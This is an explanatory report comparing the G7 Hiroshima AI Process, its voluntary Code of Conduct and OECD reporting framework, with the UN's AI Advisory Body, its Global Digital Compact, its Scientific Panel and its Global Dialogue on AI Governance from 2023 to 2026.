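# The G7 Hiroshima AI Process and United Nations AI Governance

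## What the Hiroshima Process is and how UN decisions on AI are made

The G7 Hiroshima AI Process is an effort by seven wealthy democracies and the European Union to agree on international norms for advanced artificial intelligence. It began in May 2023 under Japan's chairmanship and by the end of that year had produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers, both voluntary. The United Nations Secretary-General appointed a group of experts on AI in October 2023, and UN member states have since adopted resolutions on AI, a Global Digital Compact, and the terms for a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance.

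The G7 process is plurilateral, meaning that a limited group of countries agrees on a text and then invites others to follow it. The UN process is open to all 193 member states. Neither has produced binding law on AI. How closely the two can be linked depends a good deal on what each can decide.

### The G7 and the force of its decisions

The Group of Seven consists of the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, with the European Union as a full participant since 1981. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) points out in *What Does the G7 Do?* that the group has no charter or secretariat. Each year a different member country holds the presidency, sets the agenda and hosts the summit. Ministers and envoys known as sherpas negotiate the texts beforehand.

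The G7 cannot make law. Its communiqués are joint declarations of what the leaders intend and, unlike treaties, do not bind the states that agree to them. Countries outside the group have not agreed to them at all. The German Federal Ministry of Health says in *The Group of Seven* that the decisions are not legally binding but carry considerable political weight, because other countries and international organisations look to them. That weight has an economic basis, as CFR puts the seven members' share of the world economy in 2025 at about 45 percent. The group has a further advantage in AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies, but only national or EU legislation could oblige them to follow the G7's recommendations.

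The G7 presidency rotates each year. Japan handed over to Italy in 2024, Canada followed in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States will host in 2027. The 2026 summit at Évian ended without a joint communiqué, for the second year running. An initiative started under one presidency will lapse unless later hosts want it or a permanent body takes it on. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation that already had its own AI principles, dating from 2019, took on the Hiroshima Process.

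### The documents of 2023

The Hiroshima Process began with a few sentences in the long communiqué from the G7's May 2023 summit in Hiroshima. G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The ministers were to work with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, a multi-country initiative that runs practical projects, and to hold their discussions by the end of 2023. Suggested topics included copyright, transparency and foreign disinformation. The leaders accepted that members' policies might differ and did not ask for a common law. They stressed interoperability, which means that different countries' AI rules work together, so that complying with one helps with another.

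The first texts were ready five months later. In a statement on 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders welcomed the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct and called on developers to commit to the Code. They also instructed ministers to complete a wider package by the end of the year and to consult governments, academia, civil society and companies beyond the G7, including in developing economies.

Ministers endorsed that package, the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, on 1 December. According to the G7 ministers' statement of December 2023, it has four parts:

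- an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, which served as the groundwork for the rest
- the International Guiding Principles
- the International Code of Conduct
- project-based cooperation, such as joint work with the UN's educational and cultural agency, UNESCO, on countering disinformation

The ministers called the text, then a few weeks old, "the first successful international framework" of its kind. In their work plan, which is of more lasting interest, they committed to seek support from other governments, develop ways to monitor what companies do, and coordinate with each other in other forums, including the United Nations.

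The Guiding Principles exist in two versions. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, from October 2023, has eleven points for organisations that develop or use the most advanced systems, including companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups. The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, from G7 ministers that December, applies the same points to everyone who designs, deploys, provides or uses advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate". It adds a twelfth point on improving digital literacy and sharing information about emerging risks.

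The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* turns each of the eleven points into an action with instructions. It is much more specific than the December principles and, unlike them, applies only to developers. Action 1 is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks across a system's life. Developers should test their systems in secure environments at several checkpoints, especially before release, using both internal and independent external testers. One method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The risks to look for include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

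Under Action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, with details of its safety evaluations, limitations and red-teaming results. Under Action 9, they should give priority to systems that address the climate crisis, global health and education, in support of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The Code also refers companies to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. It therefore drew on UN texts well before anyone had to work out how the G7's and the UN's AI efforts might fit together.

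The Code's wording gives developers a lot of discretion. It repeatedly uses "where appropriate" and "are encouraged to", and it sets no numerical thresholds, deadlines or penalties. It also gives no test for which systems count as advanced, beyond mentioning the most advanced foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other applications rest) and generative systems. The G7 presented the Code as guidance for organisations to follow while governments develop more lasting and detailed rules, and left each jurisdiction free to implement it in its own way. This flexibility allowed governments with quite different plans for regulation to agree, but it also means two companies can both claim to follow the Code while doing rather different things.

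### The Reporting Framework

The monitoring tool that the ministers promised is a questionnaire. The OECD developed it at the G7's request, and it began operating in February 2025. Its questions fall under seven themes that cover the Code's eleven actions, from risk evaluation to content authentication, and the OECD publishes each organisation's answers in full on its website. Participation is voluntary. Organisations can report at any time, and the OECD invites them to update their reports every year. Version 2.0, which the OECD (2026) launched on 28 May 2026, has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and a simpler format intended to attract smaller firms. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, which makes the answers easier to compare. By 30 November 2026 the OECD listed 60 reports,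 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. These came from about 44 organisations, many of which had reported twice.

The OECD does not review or verify submissions before publishing them, and states that recognition under the scheme does not certify compliance with the Code. A report is therefore evidence of what a company is willing to say publicly. This has some value, since a false public statement can embarrass the company, but it is much weaker evidence than an audit. More than 50 organisations had promised by the end of May 2026 to report under the new version, but six months later fewer than half of them had a 2026 report on the list. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI were among those missing. The organisations that have reported come from only eleven countries, including India, Israel and South Korea, and none are from China, Africa or Latin America.

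The OECD can revise the questionnaire without a new agreement among leaders, which is an advantage over the Code. The Code dates from 2023 and does not explicitly mention AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire includes questions about them. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those described specific practices for identifying the risks, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*.

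### What the UN can decide, and with what force

Documents attributed to "the UN" can come from several different bodies. On AI, the first was a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres launched on 26 October 2023, four days before the G7 leaders welcomed their Code. The UN's *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, which contains his remarks, describes the group as independent, with members who serve in a personal capacity and don't represent governments. Such a body can only make recommendations. Its reports have no legal force and no state has agreed to them, so their influence depends on whether governments take up the ideas. Guterres timed the group's work to feed into negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. He also asked it to consider how to link the AI governance initiatives already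 under way.

A General Assembly resolution carries more authority because the member states adopt it themselves, each with one vote, but it is still a recommendation. Article 10 of the UN Charter gives the Assembly power to discuss and recommend, and according to the UN's own guide to its decision-making, only Security Council resolutions have the potential to bind states. The UN Secretariat, however, has to carry out the Assembly's requests, as the reference article *The General Assembly* explains. The Assembly can therefore pass a resolution that creates a panel on AI, gives it staff support and sets a calendar of meetings. The Secretariat must then make these things happen, but every government remains legally free to ignore the panel's conclusions.

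The UN estimates that the General Assembly adopts about 80 percent of its resolutions by consensus, meaning that no state has asked for a vote. If even one state asks for a vote, the resolution can still pass with a simple majority of those present and voting, or two-thirds on important questions such as peace and security or the budget, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. Consensus does not require unanimity, because a state can let a resolution pass and then explain its reservations about particular paragraphs.

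Adopting a resolution without a vote does not add to its legal force, but it gives the resolution political weight, because states are more likely to act on a recommendation that they helped draft and did not oppose. Consensus also limits the text to wording that no state objects to strongly enough to fight. In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI by consensus, with 123 co-sponsors, including the G7 countries and China. This shared support does not necessarily mean that the United States and China want the same rules.

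The UN's *Global Digital Compact* is a political agreement annexed to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The word "compact" gives it no legal status, and both documents are non-binding, which led Euronews (2024) to remark that implementation was uncertain. Its language is firmer than that of an ordinary recommendation, since governments set out commitments and actions that "we undertake", though only outside the military domain. A government that falls short breaks a public promise but faces no court or sanction.

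### The two routes compared

In the G7, seven governments and the EU make the decisions. They can move from a mandate to a finished code in five months because they are few and broadly agree on their aims. At the UN, any of 193 states can take part in drafting. This takes longer and tends to dilute the text, but it gives countries outside the G7 a say.

The two also have different audiences. The Hiroshima documents are mainly for the organisations that build AI, and cover matters such as who should have access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Assembly resolutions and the Compact are for governments and the UN system. The G7 has mainly produced guidance on conduct, while the UN has mainly produced shared commitments among states and new institutions for discussing them. Little in the two sets of documents directly conflicts, so a company could follow the Code fully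 while its government carried out the Compact.

Follow-up is weak in both processes, and neither has inspectors. Under the Hiroshima Process, companies can choose to answer an OECD questionnaire, and their answers are public. For the Global Digital Compact, states asked the Secretary-General to draw up a map of what the UN system and others are contributing to implementation. The UN's *GDC Implementation Map* (2025) is a draft of it. The questionnaire provides information about individual firms, while the map covers programmes and institutions.

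The timeline below draws mainly on *AI Diplomacy*, from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, and on a log of G7 steps kept by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In the G7 column, the Friends Group consists of countries that support the Hiroshima documents, and the Partners' Community of companies and other organisations that work with the Friends Group.

| Period | G7 and the Hiroshima Process | United Nations |
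|---|---|---|
| May–September 2023 | 20 May: leaders launch the Hiroshima Process. 7 September: ministers welcome the OECD report on generative AI | |
| October–December 2023 | 30 October: leaders welcome the Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct. 1 December: ministers endorse the Comprehensive Policy Framework | 26 October: Secretary-General launches the Advisory Body |
| January–July 2024 | May: Japan launches the Friends Group. 13–15 June: leaders at the Apulia summit welcome work on a reporting framework | 21 March: first General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. 1 July: resolution on AI capacity-building |
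| August–December 2024 | 26 December: G7 announces the final Reporting Framework | 19 September: Advisory Body publishes its final report. 22 September: member states adopt the Global Digital Compact |
| January–August 2025 | 7 February: Reporting Framework opens. 27–28 February: Friends Group meets in person for the first time and the Partners' Community starts. April: first company reports appear | 26 August: General Assembly sets the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue |
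| January–July 2026 | 28 May: OECD launches version 2.0 of the Reporting Framework | February: General Assembly appoints the Scientific Panel's 40 members. July: first Global Dialogue, in Geneva |

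## What the UN's advisers said about G7-style agreements

The Hiroshima Process was five months old when Secretary-General Guterres set up the Advisory Body and asked it how the world should govern AI. The body's members therefore had to assess agreements that a few countries write and others may join later. Although they highlighted that 118 countries had been left out of such agreements, they accepted that small groups have a place and doubted only that these groups could succeed alone.

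### Who the advisers were and how they worked

Guterres picked the members from government nominations and a public call in August 2023. The University of Tokyo's *Associate Professor EMA Arisa elected to the United Nations’ High-Level Advisory Body* reports more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, while the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* reports over 2,000 nominations. He chose 39 people from 33 countries, including 38 outside experts and one member from the UN Secretariat. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

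Two members came from Japan. Hiroaki Kitano was Sony's chief technology officer and an adjunct professor at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology. Arisa Ema, of the University of Tokyo, studies the social side of science and technology. Like all members, they served in a personal capacity, so they did not officially represent the Hiroshima Process. Other members included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, and two experts from China, Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan.

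The group published an interim report on 21 December 2023, less than two months after it started, then consulted for about five months and wrote the final report in under three. It heard from more than 2,000 people, held 18 detailed sessions on subjects such as education and security, and received over 250 written submissions. The consultations included a G7 meeting on AI in Trento, Italy, in March 2024. The final text represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point.

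*UN Attempts AI Power Grab. The West Is Unhappy*, a commentary from the transatlantic think tank CEPA, called the UN's way of working secretive and the consultations seemingly perfunctory, and accused the group of ignoring most of the feedback. The last charge seems too strong, since many of those consulted asked for more on data and the final report has a separate recommendation on it. The group also decided against proposing a new international AI agency, partly because governments had shown little interest in one.

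### The interim report

The main text of the *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) mentions the G7 only twice. In the first passage, the Advisory Body listed the G7 with the EU, the OECD and others as "complementary" initiatives whose sense of urgency it shared, and added that many communities, particularly in the Global South, had been largely missing from these discussions. In the second, it named the Hiroshima Process as one of nine initiatives it had examined for gaps, alongside the EU AI Act, China's interim measures on AI services and a US executive order. It did not publish separate findings on the Hiroshima Process or the other initiatives.

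One of the Advisory Body's general criticisms applies to the Hiroshima Process. The Advisory Body wrote that AI governance in many jurisdictions can amount to self-policing by the companies involved. It said self-regulation alone would not protect the public interest, and it wanted binding norms that states enforce consistently. Less than three weeks earlier, G7 ministers had endorsed a voluntary code for developers. The Advisory Body saw a special role for the UN in international security, but it did not want the UN to decide everything about AI by itself.

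In Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, David Kaye instead criticized the G7's work as one of several efforts that generally left out explicit reference to global norms. This is not quite fair to the Hiroshima Code, which does cite UN texts. He was more accurate in saying that, of the leading efforts, only the Council of Europe's draft treaty was expressly founded on international law.

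### Three gaps and seven recommendations

The UN AI Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. The body found three gaps in existing arrangements.

The representation gap is that whole regions have no part in the main agreements outside the UN. Their absence also affects the agenda. Access to computing power, the governance of training data and the use of AI in armed conflict matter a great deal to some countries in these regions, but get relatively little attention in the major initiatives.

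The coordination gap is the risk that separate initiatives will produce incompatible rules. The Advisory Body criticised the UN on this point as well. It found 29 documents specifically on AI from the UN and related organisations. None were binding, and they had mostly been written without an overall strategy.

The implementation gap is the difference between what governments and companies promise and what they do. The Advisory Body complained that compliance rests on "voluntarism", and suggested peer pressure and mutual learning as two ways to improve compliance. The criticism fitted the Hiroshima Process well at the time, because companies could not yet report publicly on how they applied the Code. The OECD opened its questionnaire for such reports five months later. The gap also includes funding. The Advisory Body estimated that building AI capacity in poorer countries would cost $350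 million to $1 billion a year.

It made seven recommendations:

1. An international scientific panel of independent experts, to report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks.
2. A policy dialogue, twice a year at the UN, for governments and other stakeholders.
3. A standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and technical standards and find what is missing.
4. A capacity development network, to link training centres that offer expertise, computing power and data.
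5. A global fund, to help countries that cannot otherwise afford these resources.
6. A global data framework, to set common principles for the data that developers use to train AI.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, to support the other six.

None of these proposals would replace the G7's work, and the scientific panel was meant to build on research by the OECD, which runs the Hiroshima questionnaire. Member states accepted the panel and the dialogue in principle three days later, in the Global Digital Compact. In the Taipei Times (2024), members of the Advisory Body called their work "the first genuinely global effort to govern AI". That description overlooks UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which their report treats as an exception to the lack of global initiatives.

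### The count of 118 countries

The main evidence for the representation gap is a count of which UN member states had joined seven AI initiatives outside the UN. The OECD's AI Principles and those of the G20, a group of large economies, dated from 2019. The other five were a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI; the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention; the G7 ministers' statement of December 2023; and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

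The seven G7 countries were party to all seven. Another 68 countries were party to at least one, and 118 to none. The regional differences are stark:

| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others (includes the US, Canada and Australia) | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
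| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| African | 54 | 48 | 89% |

A country counted as a "party" if its government had endorsed the relevant text, even though most of the texts are not binding. For the Council of Europe convention, a country counted if it belonged to the drafting group. Membership of the EU or the African Union was not enough by itself.

In a slide deck also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*, the Advisory Body labelled the G7 entry "Hiroshima AI Process", but the entry refers to the G7 ministers' statement of 1 December 2023. Only G7 members could sign that statement, so no other country could score seven out of seven. Without it, two more countries would join the G7 at the top, because they had signed the other six initiatives. The figure of 118 would stay the same, since the G7 members were all party to those six as well.

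The figure of 118 therefore does not measure how open the Hiroshima Process is. Japan launched the Friends Group of supporting countries in May 2024. The sample includes the Seoul declaration from the same month, but joining the Friends Group did not count as participation.

The count is good evidence of a regional pattern, since a different choice of large non-UN initiatives would probably not have put Africa level with Western Europe. Nine of the 118 missing countries were in the top 60 of the AI ranking that the Advisory Body used, so not all of them are marginal to the technology. But the seven initiatives overlap heavily in membership, so they are not independent tests. They also differ in kind. The Advisory Body acknowledged in a footnote that some came from established organisations and others from ad hoc invitations. Brazil and China endorsed the Bletchley declaration but not the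 Seoul one, while Mexico did the reverse.

It is harder to say why a country is missing. Some governments were not invited, while others may have lacked interest or staff. Natorski (2025) reports in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the OECD's AI Principles had nine adherents from outside the organisation in 2024, including Brazil, Argentina and the European Union, so at least some non-members could join. The count also leaves out regional work such as the African Union's AI strategy, and a signature does not show whether a country influenced the text. The United Nations' press release, *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), left out most of these caveats and described the 118 countries as "missing entirely".

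### Why selective agreements might defeat their own aims

The Advisory Body considered selective agreements understandable at an early stage, when governments are experimenting, competing over norms and unsure how comfortable they are with a new technology. But it objected to relying on them for too long. It argued that a group that limits who sets the agenda and who shares information can undermine its own goals, which include compatible rules, AI safety worldwide and a shared understanding of the science.

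The argument is strongest on compatible rules, which G7 leaders made a priority in 2023. If seven countries align their approaches while the rest write rules without having taken part in the discussion, this will reduce conflicts only among G7 members, and a company that operates worldwide will still face conflicting demands.

The argument is less clear-cut on safety. The Advisory Body held that bans on the most dangerous uses could work only with global support and monitoring. It conceded, though, that an AI system of a given ability gets cheaper over time, while the most advanced systems get more expensive. A few governments might therefore be able to supervise the most advanced developers for a while, but they would have much less control once the same abilities became cheap enough to develop elsewhere.

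In footnote 16 of its final report, the Advisory Body noted that the Hiroshima Process, the OECD Principles and the Council of Europe convention are open to new supporters. It wrote that this openness might not "deliver representation and legitimacy at the speed and breadth required" as AI spreads, but it gave no figures for the speed required.

Representation and legitimacy are also different problems. More supporters would make the Hiroshima Process more representative, which can be measured by counting them. Legitimacy depends partly on who wrote the rules, and a country that joined in 2024 had no vote on a text from 2023. Natorski distinguishes closed groups from restricted ones that let interested, like-minded countries sign up later, and puts the Hiroshima Process in the second category. Even so, its founders still control the main documents.

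The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. The Task Force's recommendations have since won wide acceptance without a treaty, and in its report the Advisory Body praised it as a possible model for AI. A G7 initiative can evidently become a global standard, but the Task Force uses peer review, and countries and companies that ignore its standards damage their reputations. The Hiroshima Process has no comparable review, so it would need more than new supporters to become a global standard.

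### The case for small groups

In its feedback on the interim report, the US government argued forcefully against concentrating AI work at the UN. It said new UN bodies would be premature until someone had shown what the existing ones could not do. It preferred specialist agencies because the risks of AI depend on how people use it, and it wanted existing standards organisations to keep setting technical standards. It also doubted that a scientific panel could reach a consensus, given how deeply AI researchers disagree. According to Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, the feedback appeared as delegations prepared to resume talks on the Global Digital Compact in May 2024. The United States had an interest in this conclusion because it has more weight in the G7 than in an assembly of 193 countries, but its concern that new bodies would duplicate existing ones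 is reasonable.

Speed is another argument for small groups. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed in August 2024 that a separate body led by independent scientists should report annually on the risks of advanced AI, because it could work faster and in more technical depth than a UN process. They still wanted broader UN reports for legitimacy. Their proposal was about assessing the science, which a small group can do well just by being right. The argument applies only partly to the G7, because rules also need other people to accept them.

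Small groups can also choose members who broadly agree. Natorski found that Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus, among others, consistently opposed various AI-related resolutions in the General Assembly. The G7 does not have to negotiate with any of them. He also found that universal membership does not give every state an equal part in the UN's work, because some have far more diplomats and expertise than others. A small delegation may have little effect on the texts it votes on.

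The Advisory Body observed that leading AI companies often have more influence over how their systems are used than most countries acting alone. An agreement among the governments that can regulate those companies may therefore achieve more than an agreement among a hundred governments that cannot. The G7 has an advantage because it includes the United States, but it leaves out China, which came second in the ranking that the Advisory Body used.

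Several authors concluded that no single institution should be in charge of AI governance. *Should the UN govern global AI?* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2024) argued for a distributed system that governments and others would revise as they learned. A March analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected overlapping institutions because the problems and the parties involved were too varied for one body.

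The UN's Advisory Body called global governance of every aspect of AI "impossible and undesirable", since states have different interests, and wrote that the UN need not perform every function itself. It wanted the UN to provide a stable forum alongside the changing series of AI summits and to make cooperation between smaller groups easier. Its diagram of the proposed system shows the UN connecting other bodies, including the G7. The Advisory Body also accepted that the UN should sometimes leave work to others, but it did not specify which tasks the G7 should keep.

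## How the UN built its scientific panel and dialogue

Governments accepted the Advisory Body's proposals for a scientific panel and a policy dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, but left nearly all the details open. They settled these eleven months later, and the resulting panel and dialogue are more modest than the advisers intended.

### From the Compact to a resolution

Paragraph 56 of the Compact contains the two main commitments on AI. Governments would establish a panel of experts within the UN to assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities, and would start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside existing UN meetings. The paragraph does not specify how often the Dialogue should meet, what the Panel should publish or who should choose its members.

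The other recommendations fared worse, as slides from the UN AI Advisory Body show. Governments asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" instead of creating a global fund. They asked for a proposal for an office to coordinate digital cooperation in general, not an AI office. The Compact calls on standards organisations to work together on interoperable AI standards and on countries to cooperate on representative data sets, but it does not create the standards exchange or the data framework that the advisers wanted.

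Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the Panel and the Dialogue. After consulting governments and other stakeholders in January and February 2025, they collected the main ideas in the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). After several drafts, the UN General Assembly adopted the final text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, without a vote.

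| | Advisory Body's proposal, September 2024 | Elements paper, February 2025 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue meetings | Twice a year | At least once a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Panel's regular output | Annual report, plus quarterly digests on AI and the Sustainable Development Goals | Assessments at least once a year | One annual summary report, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
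| Panel's other work | Ad hoc reports on emerging risks | Specialised briefs, early warnings, research on capacity gaps | Thematic briefs, if the Panel thinks them necessary |
| AI incidents | Governments voluntarily share significant ones | No mention | No mention |
| Staff | A small AI office in the UN Secretariat | A secretariat within the UN | Secretariat support within existing resources |

"Non-prescriptive" means the Panel can report that a safeguard works badly but cannot tell governments which rule to adopt. It synthesises existing research and has no mandate to do its own.

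The loss of incident sharing matters more than the shorter calendar. The Advisory Body had wanted governments to tell each other about AI incidents that stretched or exceeded their agencies' capacity to respond, which would have given the Dialogue practical work as well as speeches. The idea has since resurfaced outside the resolution. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the Panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism at a Security Council meeting in September 2026. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar request there.

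Negotiators strengthened the text in some places. The second revised draft only encouraged Panel candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, while the adopted resolution requires them to. The resolution also allows no more than two Panel members of the same nationality or affiliation, and adds open-source software and open AI models to the Dialogue's topics.

Neither the panel nor the dialogue may cover military AI, a limit carried over from the Compact. They therefore cannot make up for the neglect of armed conflict that the Advisory Body had criticized.

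### What happened to the wording on existing initiatives

The elements paper said that the Dialogue "will also build on other existing multilateral or regional AI governance processes", wording that could have given the Hiroshima Process a formal place in the UN's work. It also repeated the Compact's commitment that the Panel would draw on existing national, regional and international initiatives.

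Both passages were gone by the second revised draft, and neither appears in the fourth or in the adopted resolution. The resolution names no G7 or OECD instrument, nor any other initiative from outside the UN system, so the negotiators did not single out the G7. The closest remaining phrase refers to using "existing United Nations and multi-stakeholder mechanisms", but only to help developing countries build AI capacity.

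The drafts contain no explanation for the deletion. It is weak evidence of hostility, because Costa Rica and Spain had warned that the elements paper did not necessarily contain proposed wording for the resolution. A general reference to existing processes would also have raised the question of which ones counted.

The resolution lists "the interoperability and compatibility of artificial intelligence governance approaches" among the Dialogue's seven topics, so governments can raise the Hiroshima framework under that heading. But the Dialogue is not required to build on the framework, and its chairs need not mention it.

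### What Japan asked for and what it got

Japan had set out its position at the first consultation, on 17 January 2025. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador MIKANAGI Tomohiro* (2025), its deputy ambassador to the UN, Tomohiro Mikanagi, said Japan would look for synergies between the Hiroshima Process and the Compact, and he made three requests.

The first was that governments should settle the terms of both bodies by consensus, taking account of comments from other stakeholders, and they did. The need for consensus may have worked against Japan, however, if another government used it to block the sentence on existing processes.

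Japan's second request was for Panel members to be independent of both governments and the UN Secretariat. The resolution meets the request on the Secretariat by barring employees of the UN system. On governments, it makes only the weaker promise that members serve in a personal capacity. Government officials are not barred, and the Secretary-General is to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states. The clause on nominations appears in the second revised draft, is missing from the fourth, and reappears in the final text, so negotiators evidently disagreed about it. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, lists government among the sectors the members came from.

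Finally, Japan wanted the Dialogue to take place beside an existing multi-stakeholder forum, such as the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting where companies, engineers and civil society groups take part alongside governments. Mikanagi argued that many organisations had built up expertise on AI governance and that the Dialogue should respect it. The resolution instead attached the 2026 Dialogue to AI for Good, a Geneva summit run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, and the 2027 Dialogue to a UN forum in New York on science, technology and innovation. The New York forum is officially a multi-stakeholder one, so it is broadly the kind of venue Japan had wanted.

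### The Panel's appointment and the American objection

The Assembly had to approve the Panel's 40 members as well as its terms of reference. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office had reviewed the applications. The members' three-year term began on 12 February 2026.

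The United States asked for a recorded vote. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* gives the result as 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to a member Russia had nominated, citing his links to a state-owned bank.

The United States was thus the only G7 country to vote against, and none abstained. The UN's account lists the opponents and abstainers but not the 117 supporters. The Inquirer reported that America's allies in Europe, Asia and elsewhere voted in favour, which fits the statements by several G7 members. Cyprus welcomed the Panel on behalf of the EU, which includes France, Germany and Italy, and Canada joined its statement. The United Kingdom urged the Panel's members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. Of the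 other six G7 countries, only Japan has no statement recorded in the UN's account.

The American representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called both the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She appealed to national sovereignty and said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

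The Panel summarises research and the Dialogue holds discussions. Neither can impose a rule on anyone, so the charge of regulation does not fit the resolution well. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what such bodies might lead to, especially since the Dialogue's next chairs must seek agreement on priorities for governance. The United States also raised it late. It had not asked for a vote when the Assembly adopted the terms in August 2025, although the UN recorded that it forced one at the same meeting on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. In 2024, under President Biden, American officials had called new UN bodies on AI premature and warned of duplication, but by 2026 the complaint was that the UN should have no role in AI.

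The vote split the G7 over whether these UN bodies should exist, which makes it harder for the group to act together when it brings its own framework to them.

### The Panel's first report

On 1 July 2026, after about three months of work, the Panel published a preliminary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Its most prominent finding, as IT-Online reported, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The finding is relevant to the Hiroshima Code because the Code leaves developers to design and apply many such safeguards themselves.

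The OECD lists four of its resources that the report draws on: its index of AI indicators, its database of AI policies, the Global Partnership on AI, and a monitor that collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards. The Panel is therefore using an OECD tool to track incidents that governments declined to share through the Dialogue. The OECD does not list the Hiroshima Reporting Framework, even though it had recommended the framework to the Dialogue's organisers in April. It would probably have mentioned the framework if the Panel had cited it.

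The Panel may have found little to use in the company reports under the framework, because it synthesises research and the reports are unaudited statements about internal practice. It also had only three months to review the evidence. The Panel has since begun to publish thematic briefs, and its next annual report is due in time for the 2027 Dialogue.

### The first Global Dialogue

The President of the General Assembly launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, and the first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the Dialogue.

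Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from a civil society project on digital policy, gives more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, while EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service, gives more than 4,200. The number of countries matters more for representation. Only 75 UN members had joined any of the seven initiatives in the Advisory Body's count. If all 163 countries were UN members, at least 88 of the 118 that had joined none were in Geneva. The Dialogue therefore closed much of the representation gap in attendance, though not necessarily in influence.

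After the Panel presented its report, governments and other participants discussed how to spread AI's benefits through "inclusive and interoperable approaches". The programme then divided into four themes, which the organisers called clusters:

- the social, economic, cultural and technical implications of AI
- gaps in capacity and access between countries
- interoperability between approaches to governance
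- human rights and accountability

In the session on interoperability, a speaker for the World Intellectual Property Organization said the aim was for different systems to be able to work together on the basis of shared evidence, not to have a single model of governance or lower standards, according to a UN transcript. G7 leaders had used "interoperability" in much the same sense in 2023.

### What the Co-Chairs concluded

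López and Tammsaar released an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which they saw views converging: AI could do much for development if countries build the capacity to use it; large divides in computing power, data and skills persist; human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout an AI system's life; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

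Under the fourth area, the Co-Chairs wrote that countries need stronger cooperation to advance interoperable approaches and to "promote greater coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives". They did not name any initiatives in this passage. They presented the UN, with its universal membership, as a distinctive place for this work.

This partly restores the idea that negotiators had removed in 2025, but with less authority. Member states adopted the resolution, whereas the summary contains the Co-Chairs' own observations, which no government has to accept. Views also still differ on most of what an agreement would have to settle. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that the Co-Chairs acknowledged differences over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

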